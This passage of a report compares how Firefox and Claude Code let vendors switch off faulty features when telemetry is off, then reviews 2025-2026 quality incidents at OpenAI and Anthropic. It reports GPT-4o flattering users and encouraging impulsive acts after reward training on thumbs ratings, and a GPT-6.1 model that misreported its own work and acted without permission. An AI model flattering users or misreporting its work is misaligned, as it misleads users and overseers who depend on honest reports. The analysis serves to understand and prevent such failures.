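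Mozilla first removed the requirement for Firefox Labs, where people choose to try unfinished features, in version 146. It did the same for rollouts in version 148, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2026), published on February 24, 2026. In Firefox's settings, rollouts now come under "remote improvements". The current arrangement is:

| Route | What it delivers | Works with telemetry off? |
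|---|---|---|
| Regular updates | New versions of Firefox | Yes |
| Remote Settings | Signed data that Firefox features use | Yes |
| Remote improvements | Fixes and feature changes between versions | Yes, since version 148 |
| Firefox Labs | Features a user chooses to try | Yes, since version 146 |
| Studies | Experiments | No |

Remote Settings keeps a local copy of data from Mozilla's server. The browser updates this copy when it receives a push notification and on a 24-hour timer, according to Mozilla's *Remote Settings*. Nimbus fetches its instructions through the same service, so Mozilla could make the change in version 148 without a new delivery network, by no longer checking the telemetry setting before applying a rollout.

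The new default still leaves out some of the people who missed the first repair in 2019. Remote improvements are on by default, except for people who deliberately opted out of studies before version 148. Mozilla's *Manage remote improvements settings in Firefox* explains how to turn them on without sharing telemetry. The exception respects people's earlier choice, but those who refused experiments may not realize that they are also missing urgent fixes between regular updates.

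Turning off remote improvements can also undo a fix. A test in an April 2026 copy of Firefox's source code checks that the browser drops any rollout it has already received when an administrator disables remote improvements. If the rollout had switched off a faulty feature, the browser should return to the built-in default, which could switch the feature back on.

A browser that receives changes without sending telemetry still contacts Mozilla. Under its data policy, Mozilla counts any connection to its servers as data collection, even if it keeps nothing from the request. Some privacy-focused browsers based on Firefox reject these routes altogether. Wilkes (2026), a developer at the Tor Project, turned off rollouts, studies and Labs in Mullvad Browser's code two weeks before Firefox 148 came out.

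### The AI switch that users control

Version 148 also gave users their own switch, which OMG! Ubuntu (2026) called an "AI kill switch". The new AI Controls page in the browser's settings has a toggle named "Block AI enhancements". The toggle covers page translation, automatic descriptions of images in PDFs, suggested tab groups, link previews and a sidebar that opens chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT.

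Blocking a feature hides it and prevents its use. If the feature runs a model on the user's computer, Firefox also deletes the downloaded model. Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls* adds that the toggle affects extensions that use AI provided by Firefox. The toggle doesn't stop anyone from visiting a chatbot's website.

The setting persists across updates, and while the main toggle is on, Firefox blocks new AI features by default. People can still make exceptions, such as allowing only translation. One user on Mozilla Connect, the company's feedback forum, argued that a real kill switch should gray out the individual controls and that AI should be off until someone turns it on. Mozilla replied that it had kept the individual controls available to give people more choice.

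OMG! Ubuntu reports that Mozilla collects data on how often people use the toggle. Those figures may understate its use, because people who block AI may also be more likely to turn off telemetry.

Users can block a feature because it's faulty or because they don't want it, and they don't have to wait for Mozilla to notice a problem or for an instruction to reach the browser. Mozilla still writes the code that applies the setting, so a later version could change what the toggle covers, though outsiders can check Firefox's source code.

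The user's switch is much less help to people who don't know that anything is wrong. If link previews began sending private pages to the wrong server, anyone who had already blocked AI features would be safe, but most other users would keep using previews until they heard about the fault. Mozilla could switch previews off for them with a rollout, except in browsers with remote improvements turned off, which wouldn't get a fix until the next regular update.

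## Claude Code: opting out of telemetry also stops feature flags

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. A programmer describes a task, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands on the programmer's computer. The AI model runs on a server, so Claude Code sends it the programmer's prompts and any code or command output the model needs.

The setting that opts users out of telemetry also stops Claude Code from fetching feature flags. Firefox linked the two in a similar way until version 148. A faulty feature can do more damage in a coding agent than in a browser because the agent can delete files and run commands, so it matters whether Anthropic can still switch the feature off for users who have opted out.

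### What Claude Code sends

According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, telemetry measures speed, reliability and how people use the program, and doesn't include code or file paths. Error reports go to Sentry, a company that collects them for software developers.

When a user runs the `/feedback` command, Claude Code sends Anthropic the whole conversation, including code, and Anthropic keeps it for five years. Claude Code also sometimes asks users to rate a session. It sends only the rating, but may then ask to share the transcript with Anthropic. If the user agrees, it removes any access keys it recognizes and uploads the rest, including source code. Anthropic keeps these transcripts for up to six months.

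The defaults depend on where the model runs. Many companies use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead of connecting to Anthropic directly:

| Data | Direct connection to Anthropic | Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Usage telemetry | On | Off |
| Error reports | On | Off |
| `/feedback` reports | On | Off |
| Session ratings | On | On |
| Safety check on websites | On | On |

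However, if another application runs Claude Code and manages its connection to one of these clouds, telemetry is on by default there too.

Opting out of telemetry stops Anthropic from recording which features someone uses, but on a direct connection Anthropic still receives every prompt, including the code they ask Claude to work on. It keeps business customers' data for 30 days under its standard terms. It keeps individual subscribers' data for 30 days, or for five years if they allow Anthropic to train models on it.

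### How the opt-out works

Users control telemetry through environment variables, which are named values that a program can read from the system it runs on. Several of them affect more than one thing:

| Setting | Telemetry | Feature flags | Automatic updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| `DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1` | Off | Off | On |
| `DISABLE_TELEMETRY=0` | Off | Off | On |
| `DO_NOT_TRACK=1` | Off | Off | On |
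| `DO_NOT_TRACK=0` | On | On | On |
| `DISABLE_GROWTHBOOK=1` | On | Off | On |
| `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC=1` | Off | Off | Off |

The second row is easy to get wrong because Claude Code turns telemetry off whenever `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` has a value, even 0. In most of Claude Code's other on/off variables, 0 means no. Anthropic tells users who want telemetry back to remove the variable altogether. `DO_NOT_TRACK`, which many command-line programs recognize, follows the usual rule.

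Some people lose feature flags without having chosen to turn off Claude Code's telemetry. They may have set `DO_NOT_TRACK` years earlier for other programs. A project's shared settings file can also contain `DISABLE_TELEMETRY`, which applies to everyone working on the project. Since September 24, 2026, Claude Code has shown a notice at startup when a project's settings have turned telemetry off, according to its changelog (Anthropic, 2026).

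Since October 26, the Claude Code extension for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, has started its sessions with `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` set if the user has turned off the editor's own telemetry setting. This respects a choice the user has already made, but it means that a privacy setting in a Microsoft product also stops Anthropic's feature flags. According to the changelog, these sessions also send no error reports, even though error reports have their own opt-out variable.

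People who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft don't normally get flags at all, whatever they do about telemetry.

The link between telemetry and feature flags may have begun with the software Anthropic used. According to older documentation, Anthropic sent its usage metrics to Statsig, whose product combines analytics with feature flags, so blocking the analytics could easily have blocked the flags too. The name `DISABLE_GROWTHBOOK` refers to GrowthBook, a different flag-management product.

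There is some privacy argument for stopping flag requests when a user opts out of telemetry, since each request is another connection to the vendor and may carry an identifier. But when Claude Code connects directly to Anthropic, it already sends the user's prompts from the same computer and under the same account, so a simple flag request would reveal almost nothing new. The argument is stronger for someone using Claude Code through Amazon's cloud, because their copy might otherwise have little contact with Anthropic.

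### What stops working

The best-known feature that users lose is Remote Control, which lets them follow and direct a session on their computer from another device. Anthropic lists a dozen others. Users can't send messages between sessions on different machines, read comments on pages that Claude has published, or use the advisor, a second model that Claude can consult. Claude also stops drafting feedback reports for the user to review.

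Opting out of telemetry also disables at least one feature meant to catch mistakes. On October 1, Anthropic introduced "You should know", in which a second agent watches a session and points out things that the user or Claude might have missed.

In the blog post *DO_NOT_TRACK Breaks Claude Code Remote Control*, a developer describes losing Remote Control. He had set `DO_NOT_TRACK` in his command-line configuration to protect his privacy across several tools. When he started Claude Code with Remote Control, the program opened normally but never connected, and showed no error. He read that other people found the feature unreliable and thought that might be why.

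He found the cause only because he mistyped the command, leaving off its two leading dashes. Without them, `remote-control` is a separate command, and it displayed an error explaining that `DO_NOT_TRACK` had disabled the flags. He now clears the variable only for sessions that need Remote Control. His account shows that Claude Code had an explanation available but displayed it for only one of two similar commands. It is a single account, so it doesn't show how many people have had the same trouble.

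New users may also be missing some features until their second session, because Claude Code fetches its flags during the first session after installation.

Anthropic has been reducing the number of features that depend on flags. According to the changelog, interactive sessions have started in auto mode with telemetry off since September 25, 2026. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. Other changes that fall gave users who had opted out access to background tasks and a tool for monitoring long-running commands.

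Some of these changes concerned safety. Until August 28, sessions with telemetry off used the browser extension's own permission prompts instead of Claude Code's checks when Claude controlled Chrome. The auto mode classifier also had different default settings for people with telemetry off until August 19.

### Turning off flags but keeping telemetry

On November 6, 2026, Anthropic added the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEATURE_FLAGS`. It stops Claude Code from fetching flags, so every flag takes its built-in default, but it leaves telemetry on. `DISABLE_GROWTHBOOK` already did this, but the new name is easier to understand.

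A company might want this setting so that the program behaves the same way on every computer and changes only when the company installs a new version. With flags on, Anthropic can change the program's behavior between sessions.

Claude Code users can turn off feature flags and still send telemetry, but Anthropic doesn't appear to offer a way to turn off telemetry and keep the flags. Firefox has allowed that combination since version 148.

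Anthropic has narrower ways of sending settings to people who share no telemetry. Since October 26, copies of Claude Code that use Amazon, Google or Microsoft have downloaded a signed file of model settings from an Anthropic server. The signature lets the program check that the file came from Anthropic. A similar file could list a few features to switch off, and every user could download the same one, so Anthropic wouldn't need to know who was requesting it.

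### An emergency with telemetry off

Suppose a feature that cleans up temporary files starts deleting people's work, and Anthropic wants to turn it off. The outcome described next is inferred from Anthropic's documentation.

Anthropic could change a flag for most users, and Claude Code would receive the new value the next time it fetched its flags. Some features might not change until the user started another session.

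Someone with telemetry off wouldn't receive the change, so their copy would use the built-in default. If Anthropic had shipped the feature off by default, this user would never have had it, but if it was on by default, it would keep deleting files.

As with Firefox's remote improvements, opting out of telemetry during the emergency could undo the fix, turning the faulty feature back on in a copy that had already disabled it.

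Anthropic has tried to make features work without flags, but if a feature is on by default for people who don't fetch flags, Anthropic can't use a flag to turn it off for them. For some of these features, Anthropic also provides a variable that turns the feature off locally, but this helps only users who hear about the problem.

Claude Code already has a minor protection that doesn't reach users with feature flags off. Claude Code can connect to outside tools through a standard called MCP, and each tool comes with a description of the input it accepts. If any description is invalid, Anthropic's server rejects the whole request. Claude Code prevents this by leaving out the faulty tool, but only when flags are on.

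Anthropic would have other ways to deal with the file-deleting feature:

| Route | Would it reach someone with telemetry off? | What it could turn off |
|---|---|---|
| Feature flag | No | One feature |
| New version | Yes, if automatic updates are on | Any part of the program |
| Employer's settings | Yes, if the employer uses them | Anything with a suitable setting |
| Refusal by the server | Yes | The agent's access to the model |

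A new version would probably be the main remedy. `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` doesn't stop automatic updates, and Claude Code checks for an update about ten seconds after it starts. Anthropic releases new versions on most weekdays. On September 18, for example, it fixed a fault in version 2.1.275 that had made every request fail for people who connected through certain company gateways. But preparing a release takes longer than changing a flag, and a session left open keeps running the old code. People who have blocked all nonessential traffic would have to update by hand.

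Anthropic could act faster by refusing the agent's requests to the model. The agent can't choose its next action without the model, so it would stop almost at once, even if the user had turned off feature flags. But this would stop the whole agent to disable one feature. Anthropic could limit the refusal to faulty versions if requests carry the program's version number. A refusal also wouldn't interrupt a command already running on the user's computer.

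This option is less certain when another company provides the model. Microsoft's service forwards requests to Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic could presumably refuse them there. For Claude on Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, Anthropic would probably need the cloud company to act.

### Safety checks that need data

One of Claude Code's protections sends data to Anthropic even when the user has blocked other nonessential traffic. Before the WebFetch tool opens a web page, it sends the site's hostname, such as `example.com`, to Anthropic, which checks it against a list of unsafe sites. Anthropic receives only the hostname, not the full address or the page's contents.

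*Inspecting Claude Code's Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying*, an outside test, found that WebFetch downloads pages directly to the user's computer. Anthropic's servers aren't involved in the download, so they couldn't block a dangerous site unless Claude Code first sent them the site's name.

The check gives Anthropic a kill switch for individual websites. Claude Code remembers each answer for five minutes, so five minutes after Anthropic adds a site to the list, no copy that uses the check should still be relying on an earlier answer. This would work even for people who have telemetry off or use another company's cloud, whom Anthropic couldn't reach with a flag.

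The loss of privacy is smaller for someone connected directly to Anthropic, who will often send it the page's contents anyway when the model reads them. For someone using Amazon's cloud, the check reveals sites that Anthropic might otherwise know nothing about. The outside test also found that WebFetch can open pages on a company's internal network, where a hostname might contain the name of a secret project.

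The five-minute memory reduces the number of messages, but Anthropic still learns which sites the agent visits. If the agent reads 40 pages from one site in four minutes, Anthropic receives the hostname once instead of 40 times.

Anthropic could avoid collecting hostnames by sending the blocklist to each computer and checking hostnames there, much as CloudBees does with the rules for its flags. But the owners of dangerous sites could then read the list to see whether they were on it, and a newly discovered site would not be blocked on a computer until that computer downloaded the next copy.

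The check has its own opt-out setting, `skipWebFetchPreflight`. If a company's network blocks Anthropic's server while the check is on, WebFetch stops working, which is safer than opening pages unchecked. Anthropic suggests that anyone who turns the check off set rules for which sites the agent can visit.

Auto mode now relies on Anthropic's servers in a similar way. Since September 24, a classifier on those servers has by default checked the agent's actions for people who have telemetry off and connect directly to Anthropic. At first, Claude Code could use a built-in classifier if the server couldn't check an action. Since November 6, it has instead asked the user or refused the action, unless the user has chosen the built-in classifier. Anthropic can improve the classifier on its servers without a flag or a new version of Claude Code, so in the file-deleting example it might be able to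 block the harmful commands for people with telemetry off. That would work only in auto mode, and only if the classifier reviews that deletion.

### Settings that an employer controls

Companies can turn off parts of Claude Code for their own staff. On business plans, an owner of the company's account enters the settings on Anthropic's website, and each employee's copy downloads them. With a few exceptions, these settings override the employee's own. They can block particular models, keep the agent from reading certain files, or stop anyone from turning off its permission checks.

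Claude Code downloads these settings when it starts and then once an hour, according to *Anthropic's Configure server-managed settings*. If the hourly checks are spread evenly, a change takes an average of 30 minutes to reach a running session. *Anthropic's Deploy managed settings* describes two alternatives for companies that manage their employees' computers. The first is the operating system's policy settings, which Claude Code checks every 30 minutes, so a change takes an average of 15 minutes to arrive. The second is a settings file on the computer, which Claude Code reloads as soon as the file changes. An employer can therefore switch off a feature for staff who have telemetry off, as long as the feature has a setting and someone at the company knows about the problem.

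An employer can also turn off telemetry for all its employees by setting `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` in the same place. The employees then stop receiving feature flags, and the company no longer sees usage figures from Anthropic.

When the settings fail to arrive, Claude Code by default uses the last copy it received, or starts without these restrictions if it has never received one. A stricter option makes the program close if it can't get the latest settings. That protects the company's rules, but a network failure could then prevent everyone from working.

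Mistakes in the settings raise the same problem. A company can set a minimum version, which stops older copies of Claude Code from starting. If an administrator enters an invalid version number, the program ignores the rule, so a typing error can't lock out the whole company. Anthropic made the opposite choice for the rule that limits which organization's accounts can log in. If that entry is invalid, nobody can log in until the administrator corrects it. The minimum version doesn't affect sessions that are already open, which limits its use in an emergency.

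These settings can make an employee's computer run commands. One of Anthropic's examples runs a company's audit script after every file edit. Interactive sessions used to ask the employee to approve such a change, and closed if the employee refused. Since October 31, 2026, settings from Anthropic's servers have applied without that prompt on business accounts, so an emergency change no longer has to wait for each employee's approval. But Anthropic recommends delivering settings this way to computers that the employer doesn't otherwise manage, which may include employees' own laptops. Those employees have lost a chance to see what the company is about to run.

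Employers can also collect more than Anthropic does. Claude Code can send telemetry to a company's own servers, and optional settings add content that Anthropic's telemetry leaves out, such as the text of web pages the agent has read. A user who opts out of Anthropic's telemetry may therefore still be sending data to their employer.

Anthropic describes the settings it delivers as "a client-side control, not a security boundary". Claude Code enforces them on the employee's computer, and if the employer doesn't manage that computer, the employee can get around them without administrator rights. Claude Code also doesn't download them when it connects through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so companies using those services need another delivery method.

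### How other products separate the choices

Claude Desktop gives administrators more separate controls than Claude Code. When a company runs the desktop app through another cloud provider, administrators can turn off each type of connection independently, including telemetry, update checks and the download of the list of available models. In this setup, the app sends crash reports and product analytics by default, whereas Claude Code sends neither.

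Anthropic normally limits which internet addresses the agent can reach from inside the app. Leaving product analytics telemetry on also adds Anthropic's server to the permitted addresses, so that Claude Code can send its usage data.

Microsoft's *Manage telemetry in enterprise environments* lists four telemetry levels for VS Code: everything, errors and crashes, crashes only, or nothing. Users can therefore send Microsoft crash reports without sending a record of which features they use. A similar setting in Claude Code could keep feature flags and crash reports on while turning usage data off.

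OpenAI's Codex, a rival coding agent, also lets administrators enforce settings, through a `requirements.toml` file. *PromptArmor's Complete Settings File Builder for Admins*, a security company's tool, helps write settings files for both agents, covering telemetry, network access and the commands an agent may run. OpenAI publishes the source code of Codex's command-line program, so a company can check whether turning off telemetry there disables anything else. Claude Code's users depend mainly on Anthropic's documentation and their own tests.

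## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025: tracing and undoing faulty changes

A hosted chatbot avoids most of the delivery problems of an installed program like Claude Code, but the vendor still has to notice that something is wrong. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both released changes that made their models' answers worse. OpenAI noticed within two days and took about another day to restore an earlier model. Anthropic took up to a month to find and fix the faults it had introduced.

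### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised almost anything they said. When one of them jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model could also feed people's anger or encourage them to act on impulse.

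OpenAI had tested the update in three main ways. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of those required for a release measured sycophancy, the habit of pleasing users at the expense of honesty. In an A/B test, which compares users given the new version with everyone else, the people who tried the update seemed to like it. Expert testers also talked to the model before launch, as they do with each model, and some said it felt slightly off.

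Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a sharper disagreement inside OpenAI over this version, known internally as HH. Users in the A/B test were more likely to come back to it each day, but the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. Staff set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favorable numbers and released the update.

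### Why the ratings pointed the wrong way

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI used these ratings to train and test the model. In this kind of training, software scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as correctness and safety, and the April update added one based on thumbs ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

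A simplified example shows how that can happen. Suppose the training score has only two parts, and w is the weight on the thumbs ratings:

score = (1 − w) × main signal + w × thumbs signal

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w, the weight on thumbs feedback, is 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If w is 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model toward flattery. Any such mixture can have a point where a modest change in the weights reverses which answer wins.

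The A/B test was a poor safeguard because its data resembled the feedback used in training. OpenAI compares versions by their thumbs ratings, users' side-by-side preferences, and how much people use them, so a model trained to win approval will tend to do well.

OpenAI had plenty of telemetry. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the incident. In the same account, OpenAI attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely without showing whether the answers were good for them. If ChatGPT encourages someone to quit their job, they may give the answer a thumbs-up that evening and regret quitting months later, but the rating records only their first reaction.

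Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. One of the first warnings came in March, when people emailed Sam Altman, the chief executive, to say that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had.

### The stopgap and the rollback

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a company places before each conversation with the model. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) quotes both versions, which a user had extracted from ChatGPT. OpenAI replaced an instruction to try to match the user's "vibe" with one to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". It later confirmed that the old wording had not caused the problem.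 The new prompt was meant to reduce the flattery until the old model was back.

OpenAI started the full rollback on Monday. It took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Of the three delays described earlier, detection took about two days, the decision took hours at most, and delivery took a few hours for the prompt and about a day for the model.

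The rollback removed only some of the flattery. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman publicly called too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in math, science and coding. OpenAI couldn't use a feature flag to turn off the flattery and keep those improvements, because a model's tone and its skill at math come from the same training.

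GG therefore became the default again for hundreds of millions of people. The Times counted almost 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them ended up in the hospital, and three died. That count doesn't show which version each person was using, or whether a less flattering one would have prevented the crisis. In August, OpenAI replaced the default model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking.

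OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, which Anthropic had been running since 2022, and to give more weight to expert testers. It would offer some updates to volunteers first. It would also announce even small updates, which it had failed to do in April because it expected users to find the change subtle. Most importantly, it promised to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B results were good.

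### Three bugs in Claude at once

Anthropic's trouble that summer came from the software that runs its models. In August and early September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives these dates:

| Bug | Introduced | Undone | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | September 4 | Sonnet 4 |
| Stray characters in answers | August 25 | September 2 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
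| Likeliest words dropped | August 25 or 26 | September 4, or September 12 for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

The first bug sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for very long conversations, and those requests got worse answers. At first this affected 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests among its servers, and the number of misdirected requests rose. In the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

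Programmers using Claude Code send many requests, and about 30 percent of them had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others, because follow-up messages usually went to the same kind of server as the first. The share of requests sent to the wrong kind of server peaked at 0.18 percent on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's.

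The second bug was a faulty setting on one type of chip. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and choosing among the likely ones. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third bug had a longer history. Anthropic's models are too large for one chip, so many chips share the calculation. In 2024, some steps on these chips used more precise numbers than others and could produce different results for which token was most likely. Sometimes the most likely token was dropped from the candidates. Anthropic added a workaround that December. In August 2025 it fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround. This exposed a separate bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens.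 The shortcut could return completely wrong results under certain conditions, and even turning on debugging tools could change whether it failed.

Anthropic fixed the routing rules for the first bug and rolled back the changes behind the other two. It could not reproduce the third bug on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there as a precaution. It also replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact but slightly less efficient method. Anthropic published peak figures only for the first bug, so outsiders can't tell how much damage each of the others did.

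### Why the bugs took weeks to find

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and didn't investigate until late that month. Willison remarks in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, which lends some support to Anthropic's caution.

Once all three bugs were active, they made one another harder to detect. Each caused different symptoms on different models at different rates, so the complaints looked like random, inconsistent decline. One user might get stray Thai characters while another got slightly worse reasoning and a third noticed nothing. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to that day's change in how it distributed requests, because such changes were routine.

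Fixing one fault didn't end the problems either. In a late August notice quoted by Willison, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers for 56.5 hours and said it had rolled back the cause. The dates match those of the stray-character bug, which continued to affect Sonnet 4 until September 2. Anthropic's running public notice, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two resolved bugs on September 9 and credited users' detailed reports with helping to isolate them. Three days later, Anthropic added that the second bug had also affected Opus 3.

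Anthropic's tests missed all of this, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A coding agent that makes a syntax error, for example, may see the error message, fix it, and still pass the test.

Outright failures are much easier to spot than poor answers, because a failed request leaves an error code that software can count, while the server records a poor answer as a success. On June 16, 2026, about 10 percent of requests to several Claude models began to fail at 17:23 Universal Time, and Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) shows that the company posted its first notice six minutes later. In another outage that September, the first notice came after seven minutes, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026).

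### The part privacy played

Anthropic also said that its privacy rules had slowed the investigation. The rules limit when engineers can read people's conversations with Claude, especially conversations that nobody has reported. Engineers couldn't simply look up the bad answers users were describing, which they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs.

It's hard to tell how much delay this caused, because Anthropic gave no estimate. It said the more fundamental problem was its reliance on unreliable tests, and it also had no clear way to link complaints to recent changes. Access to conversations would have helped with some bugs more than others. An engineer who saw Thai words in an English answer would have known at once that something was broken, but one reading a slightly weak answer from Sonnet 4 would have had no reason to suspect the routing unless the record also showed which server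 had produced it.

Anthropic kept the rules and built more sensitive tests, which it said it would run continuously on the systems that serve customers. It added a check for unexpected characters before each release. It also promised tools to help engineers investigate users' reports while preserving users' privacy, and asked people to keep sending feedback.

### Did detection improve in 2026?

Thariq, an engineer on the Claude Code team, wrote on the forum Hacker News that a fault was introduced on January 26, 2026, and that the team rolled it back on January 28, as soon as they found it.

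Anthropic fared worse in the spring. Its report *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), published on April 23, describes three more changes that overlapped and looked from outside like one general decline. All three were in Claude Code and related products, and the models themselves were working normally.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering, because long pauses made the program look frozen. It told users about the change, and they soon complained that Claude seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first tried making the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on April 7 it restored the old default. The company knew what it had changed and had heard the complaints early, so it spent most of those 34 days deciding what to do.

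The second change was a true bug. From March 26, Claude Code was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour away. Instead, it deleted the reasoning again at every turn, so Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug got through human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on April 10.

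Two unrelated experiments had made that bug harder to reproduce. One was running only on the company's own staff. The other changed how the program displayed Claude's reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Flags and experiments make it easy to give people different versions of a program, so the engineers may not have the version that is failing. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use exactly the same build as the public.

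The third change was to the system prompt. On April 16, Anthropic told Claude to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and its remarks between actions to 25 words. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. After complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop in performance. They withdrew the instruction on April 20. The fault came from the same kind of quick system prompt edit that OpenAI had used as a repair the year before.

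This time, Anthropic could immediately confirm that the software running its models was unaffected, whereas in 2025 it had needed weeks to work out what was wrong there. But its tests again missed the faults at first, and Anthropic credits their discovery to users who sent feedback or posted examples that engineers could reproduce. It promised to test every prompt change on each model, and to release more gradually any change that might make Claude less capable.

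*Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI's main post-mortem of 2026, describes a sillier fault. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. The company checked for verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175 percent. The increase didn't seem alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only months later, after GPT-5.4 had made the habit worse.

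OpenAI found the source by counting words in ChatGPT's responses. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT's output. OpenAI then found that its training had rewarded the Nerdy personality for metaphors about creatures, and that the habit had spread to the model's other answers.

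OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, but that couldn't remove what later models had already learned. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress mentions of goblins, and published a command for users who preferred to run Codex without that instruction.

OpenAI's 2025 promise to let behavior block a release faced a more serious test in September 2026, when the company canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model had become less honest about what it had or hadn't done and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Deception contributed to the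 decision, whereas in early 2025 OpenAI had used its deception tests mostly to track general progress and they didn't directly block a launch. Because OpenAI canceled the model before release, no user needed a rollback.

### Where the time goes

Faster switches would have made little difference in most of these cases, because restoring the old version took less time than finding the fault. OpenAI replaced a model used by hundreds of millions of people in about a day. Anthropic's stray-character bug lasted eight days and its routing bug lasted thirty, and nearly all of that time passed before anyone understood the fault.

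There are exceptions. Anthropic had a fix for the routing bug on September 4 but didn't finish installing it on its own platforms and Google's cloud until September 16, and was still installing it on Amazon's when it published its account. Repairing the routing software is slower than returning to a known version, and the repair had to go out across several companies' systems. Fixing the lost-reasoning bug in Claude Code required a new version of the program, so users had the bug until they updated.

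OpenAI acted faster than Anthropic mainly because its fault was more visible. The flattery reached everyone at once, people could screenshot and mock it, and OpenAI had made one large update that was the obvious likely cause. Anthropic's bugs affected a minority of requests, and it had made many small changes. A staged release would have exposed fewer people to the flattery, but it might also have delayed the public complaints that persuaded OpenAI to act, since its own metrics were still favorable.

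### What feedback reveals about users

The remedies that give engineers better evidence of a fault differ a great deal in how much they expose about users.

Voluntary feedback found most of the faults described here. People consent to giving it, but clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can share more than they expect. Rating an answer in Claude, like using the `/feedback` command in Claude Code, lets Anthropic keep the entire conversation for up to five years. Anthropic separates the conversation from the person's user ID before using it, but someone who has told Claude their name, employer and medical history is still easy to recognize. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that people who have opted out of training can still rate answers, and that doing so shares the whole conversation.

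Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced the five-year retention period on August 28, 2025, when all three bugs were active. A user who had refused training but pressed thumbs-down that autumn to report a stray Thai word could therefore have extended that conversation's storage from 30 days to five years. The vendor could instead let users send only the faulty answer, along with the time it was produced and the server that produced it. For the routing bug, the time and server would have been the most useful details.

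Feedback also depends on users recognizing that something is wrong. Programmers notice when their code breaks, but users who enjoy being flattered have no reason to complain. People outside the company can also misread what they see. bcherny, who works on Claude Code, replied to one user's detailed analysis of the product by explaining that a setting hid Claude's reasoning from the screen but did not reduce it.

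### What automated reading reveals

A vendor can also have software read conversations and give its staff only totals or short summaries. This covers people who never send feedback and can reveal problems they don't recognize.

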